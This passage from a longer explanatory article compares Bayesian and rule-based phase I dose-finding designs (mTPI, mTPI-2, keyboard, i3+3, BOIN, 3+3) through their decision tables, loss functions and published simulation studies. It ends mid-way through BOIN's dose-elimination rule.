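Guo, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Interval Dose-Finding Design Addressing Ockham's Razor*, traced the entry to a general feature of Bayesian inference. Bayesian comparisons between hypotheses automatically apply a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary. A hypothesis that allows a wide range of values spreads its predictions over more possible outcomes, so the comparison favors a narrower one unless the wider one fits the data clearly better. mTPI in effect treats its three intervals as three competing hypotheses.

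Comparing the probability of the result under each interval shows the effect. If a dose's true DLT rate is 30%, the probability of exactly 3 DLTs in 6 patients is 18.5%. If the true rate is 50%, the probability is 31%, the maximum. But "too high" covers every rate from 35% to 100%, and at a true rate of 90% the probability is only 1.5%. The probability averages 17.6% over the whole upper interval and 18.5% over the equivalence interval, so the equivalence interval is selected.

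The problem comes from DLT rates between 0.85 and 1, which have about 1% of the posterior probability but make up 23% of the upper interval's length. If the upper interval ended at 0.85, its UPM would be 1.58 and the entry would be "de-escalate". The 3-in-6 entry therefore depends on whether clinicians put DLT rates of 0.9 and 0.5 in the same hypothesis, which they would not think to discuss.

### In what sense "stay" is optimal

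The mTPI rule is optimal in the formal sense, and its inventors justified it in two ways that lead to the same table.

Guo and colleagues start from a prior that gives each of the three intervals a probability of one third and spreads that probability evenly inside it. They count every wrong decision as a loss of 1 and every right one as 0. Choosing the largest UPM then minimises the expected loss. After 3 DLTs in 6 patients, this prior gives a 46% probability that the dose is acceptable, 44% that it is too toxic and 10% that it is too low, so "stay" has the lowest expected loss. Much of this result comes from the prior, which assigns a third of the initial probability to rates between 0.25 and 0.35, whereas the uniform prior assigns a tenth.

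The 2010 paper keeps the uniform prior and makes the penalties unequal instead. The penalty for a wrong decision is 1 divided by the length of the interval that contains the true rate. With the interval from 0.25 to 0.35, the penalty is 1/0.10 = 10 for leaving an acceptable dose and 1/0.65 = 1.54 for staying at a dose that is too toxic. The penalty for leaving an acceptable dose is therefore 6.5 times the penalty for keeping patients on one that is too toxic. Raising the dose when it is already too toxic also has a penalty of 1.54. Ji and colleagues chose these penalties so that all three decisions would have the same expected penalty before the trial begins.

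The entry follows exactly from these penalties. The design lowers the dose instead of staying at it only if the dose is more than 6.5 times as likely to be too toxic as to be acceptable. The chance that the dose is too low does not affect this choice, because it adds the same amount to the expected penalty of both decisions.

| DLTs in patients treated | 2 in 4 | 3 in 6 | 4 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
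| Probability that p is above 0.35 | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Probability that p is between 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.132 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Ratio | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| mTPI decision | Stay | Stay | De-escalate |

The observed rate is 50% in all three columns. The ratio rises slowly as the number of patients grows and passes 6.5 between six and eight patients. The value 6.5 is the length of the upper interval divided by the length of the equivalence interval. Few clinicians would say that leaving a good dose is 6.5 times as bad as staying on a toxic one.

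### Equal intervals: mTPI-2

Guo and colleagues fixed the design in mTPI-2 by keeping the equivalence interval and dividing the rest of the range into intervals of the same width, with a shorter one at each end if the widths don't fit exactly. The design escalates if the interval with the largest UPM is below the equivalence interval, and de-escalates if it is above. Here is the 3-in-6 case again, with the same Beta(4, 4) posterior.

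| Interval for p | Posterior probability | UPM | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | Escalate |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.12 | Escalate |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.58 | Escalate |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.129 | 1.29 | Stay |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.192 | 1.92 | De-escalate |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.217 | 2.17 | De-escalate |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.192 | 1.92 | De-escalate |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.129 | 1.29 | De-escalate |
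| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.58 | De-escalate |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.12 | De-escalate |
| 0.95 to 1 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | De-escalate |

The interval from 0.45 to 0.55 has the highest UPM, 2.17, so the mTPI-2 entry is "de-escalate". The posterior is the same as before, and the only change is that rates near 100% no longer lower the average for rates near 50%.

Repeating the calculation for cohorts of three shows where else the two designs disagree.

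| Patients evaluated at the current dose (n) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mTPI: escalate if x is at most | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| mTPI: de-escalate if x is at least | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| mTPI-2: escalate if x is at most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| mTPI-2: de-escalate if x is at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

mTPI also stays after 4 DLTs in 9 patients and after 5 in 12, where mTPI-2 lowers the dose. After 2 in 9 the error runs the other way. The observed rate is 22%, and mTPI-2 raises the dose while mTPI stays, which keeps patients on a dose that is probably too weak. Guo and colleagues compared the two tables for a range of targets and up to 30 patients, and found that every difference was a "stay" in mTPI that became something else in mTPI-2. The change always went in the direction of the observed rate, up when it was below the target and down when it was above.

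The designs differ most at low targets, where the interval above the target is longest. Guo and colleagues give the example of a 10% target with an equivalence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. After 3 DLTs in 12 patients, the observed rate is two and a half times the target, and the probability that the true rate is above 0.15 is 88%. mTPI still stays at the current dose, because the UPM is 1.15 for "stay" and 1.04 for "de-escalate". mTPI-2 de-escalates and removes the current dose from the trial, because the probability that its rate is above the target is more than 95%. As they describe mTPI, it checks the safety rule that would remove the dose only when the decision is "de-escalate", so a wrong "stay" also skips the safety check.

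At a 25% target with the interval used in the elranatamab trial, mTPI and mTPI-2 both lower the dose after 3 DLTs in 6 patients. After 2 DLTs in 6, mTPI keeps the current dose, while mTPI-2 lowers it.

Guo and colleagues print a Bayes factor beside each mTPI-2 entry to show how strongly the data support that decision. It is the UPM of the chosen interval divided by the largest UPM among the intervals that lead to a different decision. For 3 DLTs in 6 patients it is 2.17/1.29, or 1.68, and for no DLTs in 12 patients it is 19.56. For the five "stay" entries in the columns above, it ranges from only 1.02 to 1.08. After 1 DLT in 3 patients, for example, the evidence for staying is only 2% stronger than the evidence for lowering the dose. An ordinary decision table shows the decision but not the strength of the evidence for it. Guo and colleagues suggest that a future design might choose at random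 between two decisions when the Bayes factor is very close to 1.

With a 30% target, the mTPI-2 rows above match BOIN's. The two designs give the same dose decisions for every count up to 13 patients and first differ at 5 DLTs in 14 patients, a rate of 0.357. That rate is just below BOIN's upper boundary, so BOIN keeps the same dose, while mTPI-2 lowers it. Designs with quite different derivations can therefore produce nearly the same table.

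### The keyboard design

Yan, Mandrekar and Yuan (2017), in *Keyboard*, proposed a design that makes the same correction and is easier to picture. Pan, Lin and Yuan (2017) described it in full in *Statistical Properties of the Keyboard Design with Extension to Drug-Combination Trials*. The equivalence interval is called the "target key", and keys of the same width extend from it in both directions, like the keys of a piano. With a 20% target and a target key from 0.15 to 0.25, there is one key to the left, from 0.05 to 0.15, and seven to the right, ending at 0.95.

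After each cohort, the "strongest key" is the one with the largest posterior probability. The dose goes up if this key lies to the left of the target key, goes down if it lies to the right, and stays the same if it is the target key. All the keys have the same width, so their probabilities can be compared without dividing by length. In the 3-in-6 example, the strongest key is the one from 0.45 to 0.55, with probability 0.217.

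The posterior curve peaks at the observed rate x/n, so the strongest key is usually the one that contains x/n. Clinicians can use this to check most of a keyboard table without computing posterior probabilities. When x/n is near the edge of a key, the neighbouring key can be the strongest because the curve is lopsided.

Pan and colleagues prove three results about the design. It has the same long-memory coherence as BOIN. With unlimited patients, it settles on a dose whose true rate lies within the target key, if there is one. Its decisions also minimise an expected loss, but the loss is an odd one for a dosing decision. It counts an error whenever the strongest key doesn't contain the true rate, even if the dose moves in the right direction. If the true rate is 0.60 and the strongest key runs from 0.45 to 0.55, lowering the dose is correct, but the loss is still 1. So the third result shows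 that the strongest key is the best guess at which key contains the true rate, and the dose decision follows from that guess.

### Are mTPI-2 and keyboard the same design?

Yuan Ji, who led the work on mTPI, calls the two designs identical in his tutorial slides (Ji (2020), in *Detangle Modern Dose-Finding Designs*). *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* also treats them as one design with two names. They are identical for most targets, but published descriptions differ in how they handle the leftover pieces at the ends of the range.

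mTPI-2 keeps the short end pieces and compares them by UPM. Pan and colleagues leave them out of the keyboard design altogether, as do Yang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing phase I dose-finding trials design through dynamic borrowing information*. A third version comes from Barnett, George and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, who allow shorter keys at the ends but pick the strongest key by probability, without dividing by length.

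These differences don't affect any decision as long as at least one full key fits below the target key. The posterior curve has a single peak. If its average height is greatest over the short piece next to zero, the curve must be falling by the time it reaches the target key. The full key in between therefore also has a greater average height than the target key, so all three versions raise the dose. The same reasoning applies at the top of the range, where many full keys fit above the target key for the usual targets.

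A low target can leave no room below. With a 10% target and a target key from 0.05 to 0.15, which are the settings in Guo and colleagues' own example, the only piece below the target key runs from 0 to 0.05. Suppose that none of the first three patients has a DLT:

- In mTPI-2, the short piece has a UPM of 3.7 and the equivalence interval has 2.9, so the dose goes up.
- If the short piece counts as a key and the keys are compared by probability, it loses by 0.19 to 0.29, and the dose stays the same. The dose would not go up until ten patients had been treated without a DLT.
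- If the short piece is left out, there is no key to the left of the target key. The table has no "escalate" entry anywhere, and the trial can never leave its lowest dose except by stopping.

Pan and colleagues write, citing the original keyboard paper, that ignoring the ends causes no problem for decision making. That holds for the 20% target in their example and, with keys 0.10 wide, for any target of 15% or more. At a 10% target, investigators can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target key. A key from 0.07 to 0.13 leaves room for a full key below it, from 0.01 to 0.07, and the dose then goes up if three patients have no DLTs. The first column of the printed table shows whether a program has handled the ends sensibly.

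### The dispute over mTPI

According to Ji and Yang, Yuan's group argues that UPM itself is a poor basis for dosing because it leads to questionable decisions, such as staying at a dose after 3 DLTs in 6 patients. Yan and colleagues add that mTPI "tends to overdose patients" and present their keyboard design as an upgrade. The arithmetic partly supports the objection, because a UPM is not the probability that a dose is too toxic. After 3 DLTs in 6 patients, "acceptable" has a higher UPM than "too toxic", although "too toxic" is six times as probable.

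Guo and colleagues reply that mTPI's decision is not statistically wrong, since it is optimal under its stated prior and loss. They changed it anyway because, they argue, patient safety often outweighs statistical optimality in trials with human subjects. They also call some of mTPI's decisions "suboptimal" and present mTPI-2's rules as theoretically optimal. But their theorems show that each design is optimal for its own set of intervals, so optimality alone isn't a reason to choose one table over the other.

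Ji defends the original entry more firmly. He points out that mTPI lowers the dose after 4 DLTs in 8 patients, and argues that this is reasonable because six patients leave more uncertainty than eight. Rules that only compare x/n with fixed boundaries, such as BOIN's, treat 3 in 6 and 3,000 in 6,000 alike. In his view, whether mTPI is unsafe depends on the loss function. (His slides disclose that he co-founded a company called Bayesoft and consults for Cytel, which owns a commercial platform for designing such trials.)

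He is right about the loss function, but his appeal to sample size is weaker. Going from six patients to eight raises the probability that the true rate is above 35% from 80% to 83%, which hardly justifies a different decision. The entry changes because the ratio in the table above passes 6.5. Uncertainty alone doesn't favour staying. If clinicians regard staying on a toxic dose as even a fifth as bad as leaving an acceptable one, lowering the dose after 3 in 6 has the smaller expected loss. Defending the entry requires a clinical argument for a ratio above 6.2, which neither Ji's slides nor the mTPI papers give. Ji mentions a more natural alternative, a loss that grows with the distance between the true rate and the target.

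### How readers found the entry

The people who objected to mTPI's table only had to see that its decision for three DLTs in six patients was "stay" and compare that with what they would do in the clinic. The theorems about mTPI would not have alerted them to the problem. Coherence forbids raising the dose when half the patients have had a DLT, but it allows staying at the same dose. Ji and colleagues also proved that mTPI makes the correct decision once enough patients have been treated, but that result does not show that its decision after six patients is correct.

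Ji's group first responded in 2015 by letting users of its software overwrite individual entries by hand. Guo and colleagues describe this as flexible but lacking a solid statistical justification, so that nobody could properly assess the altered design. mTPI-2 replaced these manual edits with a rule that changes the disputed entries and can be checked like any other. The 2010 paper had already presented as an advantage that physicians could see every possible decision before a trial began, so the revision came about six years after the table could first be inspected. Publishing a table makes a bad entry easy to find, but someone still has to look for it, and the design's owners have to agree to change it.

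Publication also helps readers catch mistakes in the papers themselves. The introduction to the 2010 paper says to choose the interval with the lowest UPM, but its algorithm correctly uses the largest. When Ji and Yang explain how mTPI-2 fixed the 3-in-6 entry, they give the new decision as "stay", which contradicts both the table in Guo and colleagues' paper and the purpose of the revision. The correct decision is to de-escalate, because the posterior probability is 0.217 for the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 and only 0.129 for the target interval from 0.25 to 0.35.

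## Checking a table before it is used

Readers found by looking at the table that mTPI stays at the current dose after 3 DLTs in 6 patients. The table couldn't show how often a trial would reach that cell or how much the decision would affect patients. To estimate both, statisticians simulate thousands of trials using assumed toxicity rates. Investigators need to inspect the table and run simulations, because averages across simulated trials can hide a bad cell, and a table can perform badly even when every cell looks sensible.

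### Reading every cell

Statisticians usually defend a design with its operating characteristics, meaning its average results over many simulated trials. Ji and Yang point out that clinicians often find these averages as opaque as the models, and that few convenient tools could produce them for several designs at once. A decision table can be read without software. A table for up to 12 patients at a dose has 90 cells, and most can be checked at a glance, since nobody disputes what to do after 0 or 8 DLTs in 9 patients.

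Ji and Yang also compared whole tables with a score. They gave each cell 1 point for "escalate", 2 for "stay" and 3 for "de-escalate", for every count up to 51 patients, and added up the differences between designs. The CRM can give different decisions for the same count, so they averaged its decisions over simulated trials. By this score, mTPI-2 was slightly more cautious than BOIN in most settings, and the CRM was generally the most aggressive. The score is crude because it gives a cell for 51 patients the same weight as a cell for three, even though every trial with cohorts of three uses a three-patient cell and almost none will treat 51 patients at one dose.

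Deciding which cells are acceptable is harder. Liu, Wang and Ji (2019) write in *The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* that there is no consensus, and that the answer often depends on a review committee's experience, preferences and common sense. Everyone would lower the dose after 3 DLTs in 3 patients. But clinicians widely accept that a 3+3 trial repeats the dose after 1 DLT in 3 patients, which is twice the target rate of 1 in 6 that they attribute to that design. Ethics committees and regulators have objected when mTPI repeats the dose after 3 DLTs in 6 patients with a 30% target, even though the observed rate is only 1.7 times the target.

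Liu and colleagues explain the difference by removing one DLT from each result. The first becomes 0 in 3, far below the target, so three patients can't show whether the dose is too toxic. The second becomes 2 in 6, or 33%, which is still above 30%.

They turned this reasoning into a rule-based design called i3+3, where the "i" stands for "interval". The clinicians choose a target and an equivalence interval, as in mTPI, and the decision follows from the observed rate:

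- If x/n is below the interval, escalate.
- If x/n is inside the interval, stay.
- If x/n is above the interval, take away one DLT and look at (x − 1)/n. If that is below the interval, stay. Otherwise de-escalate.

With an interval from 0.25 to 0.35, 3 DLTs in 6 patients give a rate of 0.50, which is above the interval. One fewer DLT would give 0.33, which is inside it, so the dose goes down. With a 17% target and an interval from 0.12 to 0.22, 1 DLT in 3 patients gives 0.33, which is above the interval. One fewer DLT would give 0, which is below it, so the dose stays the same, as in 3+3, whereas mTPI-2 would lower it.

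These decisions don't use a prior or posterior. The design does use Bayesian calculations to eliminate doses that are very probably too toxic and to choose the MTD at the end.

### Four tables side by side

The table below lists every decision at 3, 6 and 9 patients for a 30% target. BOIN uses its default boundaries, and the other three designs use an equivalence interval from 0.25 to 0.35. Bold marks the cells where one design differs from the others.

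| DLTs in patients treated | BOIN | mTPI | mTPI-2 | i3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| 1 in 3 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 2 or 3 in 3 | De-escalate | De-escalate | De-escalate | De-escalate |
| 0 or 1 in 6 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| 2 in 6 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 3 in 6 | De-escalate | **Stay** | De-escalate | De-escalate |
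| 4 to 6 in 6 | De-escalate | De-escalate | De-escalate | De-escalate |
| 0 or 1 in 9 | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| 2 in 9 | Escalate | **Stay** | Escalate | Escalate |
| 3 in 9 | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 4 in 9 | De-escalate | **Stay** | De-escalate | De-escalate |
| 5 to 9 in 9 | De-escalate | De-escalate | De-escalate | De-escalate |

BOIN, mTPI-2 and i3+3 give the same table, although i3+3 needs only a comparison simple enough to do in your head. mTPI differs from them on three of the 21 possible counts.

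Up to 13 patients, i3+3 differs from BOIN in three cells, which are 1 DLT in 1 patient, 1 in 2 and 2 in 5. In each case BOIN lowers the dose and i3+3 keeps it. Liu and colleagues warn that keeping the dose may be too risky in the first two cases, but add that trials rarely make a decision after one or two patients. Some do, because investigators who want to move quickly through the low doses often treat one patient at a time until the first DLT. The 2-in-5 cell is easier to overlook, but it can arise whenever one of six patients can't be evaluated. Under a uniform prior, there is then a 74% probability that the true DLT rate is above 30%. A reviewer who reads only the columns for 3, 6 and 9 patients would miss all three cells.

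The i3+3 rule also allows for coarse data in only one direction. After 1 DLT in 5 patients, the observed rate is 20%, which is below the interval, and one more DLT would put it above. By the same reasoning, the evidence is too coarse to act on, but the rule still raises the dose.

### Different settings, same table

Designs with different derivations can agree because small trials allow few distinct tables. Lu (2024) counted them for BOIN in an unreviewed preprint, *Should the Choice of BOIN Design Parameter p.tox Only Depend on the Target*. The "p.tox" of the title is the R package's name for φ2, the rate that counts as too toxic. For a 30% target, cohorts of three and at most 12 patients at a dose, Lu drew 100,000 random pairs of φ1 and φ2, computed the table for each, and found only 36 different tables.

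BOIN's default for φ2 at this target is 42%. Lu found that any value from 36.8% to 54% gives the same decisions, as long as φ1 stays within its own range, which is 15.6% to 20.4% for the default of 18%. A committee deciding between 40% and 50% for φ2 would therefore get the same table either way. Lu recommends reading φ2 as a range of rates and comparing designs by their tables.

The ranges can be very wide. With a 10% target, cohorts of five and the same limit of 12 patients, a φ2 of 33% gives the same table as the default of 14%. Lu considers this a possible problem for trials in children, where a 33% DLT rate could be far too high. But that table isn't lax, since it lowers the dose after 1 DLT in 5 patients or 2 in 10. The problem is that φ2 looks like a precise safety limit, when a table with only two columns is too coarse to apply one.

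Lu also searched for BOIN settings that reproduce 3+3, and found 8,127 among 700,000 random sets. Their targets run from about 18% to 29%, and their φ2 values from 39% to 99%. All of them need a much more aggressive elimination rule than BOIN's usual one, which closes a dose when the probability that it is too toxic exceeds 95%. A 3+3 trial abandons a dose after 2 DLTs in 6 patients, when the probability that it is too toxic is only 76% with a 25% target. With the same target, the probability is 74% after 1 DLT in 3, when a 3+3 trial continues at the dose, so the cutoff has to fall between 74% and 76%.

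Even then, BOIN matches only a variant of 3+3. Traditional 3+3 stops a trial when three patients have had no DLT at a dose and the next dose up is already closed, whereas BOIN would treat more patients at the current dose. Yuan and colleagues describe 3+3 as a special case of BOIN, but Lu says this holds only for a version of 3+3 that adds three more patients at that point. The difference is in the stopping rule, which a table of escalate, stay and de-escalate entries doesn't show.

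### Simulating trials

A table can have faults that a reader can't see in any one cell, because they come from a sequence of decisions. In the earlier example, more than a third of 3+3 trials never reached the dose that the investigators wanted, although no single cell of the 3+3 table would alarm a clinician.

To simulate a trial, a statistician writes down a scenario, which is an assumed true DLT rate for each dose. The program starts at the lowest dose, draws each patient's outcome at random using the assumed rate, looks up the decision in the table, and continues until it reaches the planned number of patients or a stopping rule applies. It then selects an MTD and compares it with the true one. After thousands of repetitions, the statistician can report how often the design selected the true MTD and how many patients were treated at each dose.

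The simulation results depend on more than the table. The statistician also has to fix the cohort size, the number of patients, the elimination rule and the method for choosing the MTD. The simulation also assumes that every patient's outcome is known on time. Random error is the smallest concern. With 10,000 simulated trials, the standard error of a correct selection rate near 50% is half a percentage point, and with 1,000 it is 1.6 points. Simulating more trials reduces this error but doesn't correct for unrepresentative scenarios.

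Averages over all doses and scenarios can also hide a bad cell when few trials reach it. Suppose a dose has a true DLT rate of 50% and the trial uses cohorts of three. The chance of 1 DLT in the first three patients and 2 in the next three is 14%, so most trials never reach mTPI's disputed cell at that dose. When a trial does reach it, three more patients receive a drug that will, on average, cause a DLT in one or two of them.

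### What Yuan's group found

Yuan and colleagues compared 3+3, mTPI and BOIN in simulated trials with five doses and 30 patients, using targets of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. For each target, they ran 10,000 trials in each of 16 scenarios, which placed the MTD at different doses and varied the gaps around it.

At a 25% target, BOIN's correct selection rate was mostly 12 to 16 percentage points higher than 3+3's, and almost three times as high when the highest dose was the MTD. BOIN also did better than mTPI, often by 6 to 10 points at targets of 15% and 20%.

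They measured overdosing as the share of trials in which more than 60%, or more than 80%, of the patients received doses above the MTD. They argue that an investigator runs one trial and wants to know the chance that it will go badly wrong. The average number of overdosed patients can hide that chance. A design that overdoses 20% of patients in every trial has the same average as one that overdoses 80% in a quarter of trials and none in the rest.

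mTPI had the highest risk of overdosing a large share of patients. At a target toxicity rate of 25%, it often had more than a 40% chance of giving overly toxic doses to over 60% of patients, and more than a 30% chance of giving them to over 80%. In most scenarios, BOIN's risk of overdosing 80% of patients was less than half of mTPI's. At targets of 25% and 30%, the 3+3 design generally had the lowest risk of overdosing, but it also had the highest risk of leaving more than 80% of patients on doses below the MTD.

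In all 64 scenarios, one dose has a true rate exactly equal to the target, so the simulations do not cover cases where even the lowest dose is too toxic or where the target falls between two doses. The simulations also enrolled patients one at a time under BOIN and mTPI, but in threes under 3+3. Both BOIN and mTPI raise the dose after one patient without a DLT, so three such patients bring the trial to the fourth dose, when a 3+3 trial would have reached only the second. This affects the comparison with 3+3 more than the comparison between BOIN and mTPI, which moved at the same pace.

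### What Ji's group found

Ji and Yang wanted scenarios that the designers had not picked themselves, so they used ones entered by users of a free web tool that Ji's group ran for simulating phase I trials. From April 2014 to September 2016, those users entered 2,447 distinct combinations of true rates, target, sample size and cohort size. Ji and Yang simulated 2,000 trials for each combination under each design, or about 4.9 million per design. The users weren't a random sample of investigators, and anyone who tried the same rates with two sample sizes contributed two scenarios, but the collection is far more varied than a list written for one paper.

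Safety here means the average share of patients treated at or below the true MTD. mTPI-2 was the safest, with BOIN slightly behind, followed by mTPI, the CRM and 3+3. The interval designs and the CRM selected the correct MTD at similar rates, with mTPI-2 slightly ahead, and 3+3 was clearly the worst.

Two smaller sets of scenarios gave similar results, but the ranking of the top designs changed. In 42 scenarios from an earlier paper, the CRM chose the MTD most often and mTPI came second, just ahead of mTPI-2 and BOIN. In 1,000 randomly generated scenarios with a 20% target, mTPI-2, BOIN and the CRM performed about equally and mTPI was slightly worse. Ji and Yang add that Bethany Jablonski Horton and colleagues, who belong to neither group, had earlier found that the CRM and BOIN perform well in scenarios of this kind. These differences are a poor reason to prefer one of these designs, because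 they are small and the ranking changes with the choice of scenarios.

Liu and colleagues then tested i3+3 in 42 scenarios, simulating 1,000 trials of 30 patients in cohorts of three for each. It performed about as well as mTPI, mTPI-2, BOIN and the CRM. They also tested the Bayesian logistic regression model, a model-based design, and barred it from using any dose with a 50% or greater probability of a true DLT rate above the equivalence interval. This model was safer than i3+3 but, like 3+3, chose the MTD less often. They suggest that a simple rule can match statistical models because safety rules restrict the models so heavily that a few rules can approximate them. A simpler reason for the 30% target is that, with cohorts of three, i3+3 and default BOIN give the same decision for every count up to 18 patients at a dose. The simulation used BOIN boundaries of 0.25 and 0.35, which change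 only the decision for 3 DLTs in 12 patients.

### Why the numbers don't line up

The two groups didn't count the same things as correct or safe.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Ji and Yang, main set | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 16 for each of four targets | 2,447 from users of a web tool | 14 for each of three targets |
| Trials per scenario | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients per trial | 30 | Varies | 30 |
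| Correct choice of MTD | The one dose exactly on target | Any dose in the equivalence interval | Any dose in the equivalence interval |
| Measure of safety | Share of trials that overdose more than 60% or 80% of patients | Average share of patients at or below the MTD | Average share of patients at or below the MTD |

One of Yuan and colleagues' scenarios has a 20% target and true rates of 8%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 35%. They count only the third dose as correct and treat every patient at the fourth as overdosed. With an equivalence interval from 0.15 to 0.25, Ji and Yang's definition would accept the second, third and fourth doses as true MTDs and count patients at the fourth as safely treated. A design that often settled one dose too high would therefore look poor under Yuan and colleagues' definition but fine under Ji and Yang's. Either definition is defensible, since few clinicians would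 worry about the difference between 20% and 25%, but because the definitions differ, readers cannot compare the two papers' correct selection rates.

The wider definition can also make every dose in a scenario a correct choice. One of Liu and colleagues' scenarios for a 30% target has six doses with true rates from 25% to 35%. All six count as the MTD, so a design is wrong only if it finishes without choosing a dose.

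In Liu and colleagues' own tests of i3+3, widening the interval from a single point at 30% to a range from 24% to 36% raised the correct selection rate from 48% to 67%. The share of patients with a DLT hardly changed, from 24.6% to 24.3%. With cohorts of three, the decision tables for the two intervals are identical for up to nine patients at a dose and differ in only a cell or two per column after that. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher selection rate to more doses counting as the MTD. The wider interval also changes which dose i3+3 may select at the end, so not all of the gain comes from counting more doses as correct, but patients in the two sets of trials had nearly the same experience.

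### The dispute over sample size

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether mTPI is safer than 3+3. In 2013 Yuan Ji and Sue-Jane Wang, a statistician at the FDA, published simulations in which mTPI was safer. Three years later Ying Yuan and colleagues found that 3+3 was safer at the 25% and 30% toxicity targets, and attributed the earlier result to the way that paper had matched sample sizes.

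A 3+3 trial has no fixed sample size, because it ends when it finds a dose with too many DLTs. mTPI and BOIN trials enroll a number of patients set in advance, so a fair comparison needs a way to match the sample sizes. According to Yuan and colleagues, Ji and Wang gave mTPI the average number of patients that 3+3 used. In a scenario with true DLT rates of 12%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, that average is 13.9.

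The objection is that a trial of 14 patients has little chance to overdose anyone. If it uses cohorts of three and starts at the lowest dose, the first nine patients must receive the first three doses, none of which is above a 30% toxicity target. At most five of the 14 patients (36%) can then receive the two toxic doses, whatever the table recommends. With 30 patients, the maximum is 21 (70%). Some 3+3 trials run well past 14 patients and can reach the higher doses, so the 14-patient limit reduces overdosing only in the mTPI trials. Yuan and colleagues add that the average length of a 3+3 trial also reflects how many patients it takes to reach the MTD, which gives the other design an unfair advantage in finding it.

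Their solution was to give every design 30 patients. When a 3+3 trial stopped early, the remaining patients received the dose it had chosen, as in the expansion cohorts that real trials often add. This is closer to practice, but the comparison still isn't neutral. 3+3 tends to choose low doses, so most of its extra patients are safe from overdosing, while mTPI continues to test doses on both sides of the target with its extra patients.

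Yuan and colleagues also settled part of the question without simulation, by comparing table cells. They compared mTPI with two versions of 3+3, one for a low target and one for a high target. After 2 DLTs in 6 patients, the low-target version lowers the dose, while mTPI with a 20% target keeps it the same. After 3 in 6, the high-target version lowers the dose, while mTPI with a 30% target keeps it the same. mTPI is not more cautious than the corresponding version of 3+3 in any cell for three or six patients, and they conclude that it can't in theory be safer than 3+3. "Can't" is too strong for a claim about whole trials, where the result also depends on when each trial ends. But the cells alone give reason to expect mTPI to put more patients on toxic doses than 3+3, and to be suspicious of a simulation that reports the reverse.

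In 2017, Ji and Yang again ranked 3+3 as the least safe design, based on the average share of patients treated at or below the MTD. Readers of such a ranking should check how many patients each design had and which doses the extra patients received.

### Who ran the comparisons

In all three sets of simulations, researchers tested a design they had invented, and it did well. They also chose the settings for the rival designs. Yuan's group, for example, ran mTPI with an interval of 3 percentage points on either side of the target, where Ji's group usually uses 5. Yuan's group also left out the CRM because it is harder to use, and cited Liu and Yuan's earlier finding that BOIN and the CRM perform comparably. None of this makes the results wrong, and the groups agree that 3+3 is the worst at finding the MTD.

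Barnett and colleagues, who did not invent BOIN or the keyboard design, tried to remove this advantage in their 2024 comparison of designs for trials that combine two drugs. They first tuned each design by searching for the settings that gave the most correct selections within a safety limit. They then compared five designs that assume no dose-toxicity curve, including BOIN and keyboard, with three model-based designs. The designs without a curve chose the right combination about as often as the model-based ones and were safer in several scenarios.

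That supports the inventors' claim that simple tables can compete with full models, but it is indirect evidence about the tables in single-drug trials. With two drugs, BOIN's boundaries only determine whether to raise, keep or lower the dose. A second rule chooses which drug to change, and when neither of the possible combinations has been tried, BOIN picks one at random.

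## Running a trial from the table

Running a real trial from a decision table requires the same settings as simulating one. Investigators write these settings into the protocol, the plan that an ethics committee reviews before anyone enrols. The protocol also has to settle questions that a simulation can skip, such as which patients to count. Otherwise, two teams with the same table and the same patients could arrive at different doses.

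### What the protocol fixes

Every decision depends on x and n, so the protocol has to define both. It lists the side effects that count as DLTs and sets the observation window, the period of treatment during which they count towards x. In the pazopanib trial, the window was the first cycle. The protocol also defines which patients are evaluable and so count towards n. Someone who receives too little of the drug, or leaves before the window ends, may not count. Standard BOIN also makes each cohort wait until the previous patients' windows have closed, which is a problem when side effects appear late.

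Most trials start at the lowest dose. Yuan and colleagues also allow a higher start, such as the second-lowest dose, which leaves a lower dose to fall back on. At the lowest dose, "de-escalate" means staying at that dose, which can look harsh. If two of the first three patients have a DLT there, a BOIN trial with a 30% target gives the same dose to three more people, even though there is a 92% probability that its true DLT rate is above the target. The 3+3 rules would end the trial at that point.

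The cohort size can vary, because the table has a column for every n. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a study of BOIN and the CRM in which modest departures from the planned cohort size had little effect on performance. To save time, some investigators use accelerated titration, in which they treat one patient per dose until the first DLT and then switch to cohorts of three. According to Yan and colleagues, this improves the choice of MTD when patients are scarce (fewer than about 1.5 cohorts per dose) and the low doses are probably safe. If the low doses are toxic, it raises the risk of overdosing.

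Because the protocol also fixes the maximum sample size, a statistician can simulate several sizes beforehand and pick one at which the design finds the MTD often enough. Yan and colleagues give an example with 30 patients, a target toxicity rate of 30% and true toxicity rates of 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. In 1,000 simulated trials, BOIN selected the correct dose, the third, 54% of the time, the second 23% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time.

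The protocol should name the software, its version and every setting. The web application by Zhou and colleagues had reached version 3.0.18.0 by June 2026, and a trial that began years earlier may have used a different version. Yan and colleagues also recommend printing the design's flowchart in the protocol so that clinicians can follow the procedure without the software.

### Closing a dose

A "de-escalate" entry moves the next cohort down one level, but the trial can come back to the dose later. BOIN's elimination rule is permanent. It closes a dose and all higher ones if at least three patients have had the dose and

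Pr(p > φ, given x DLTs in n patients) > 0.95

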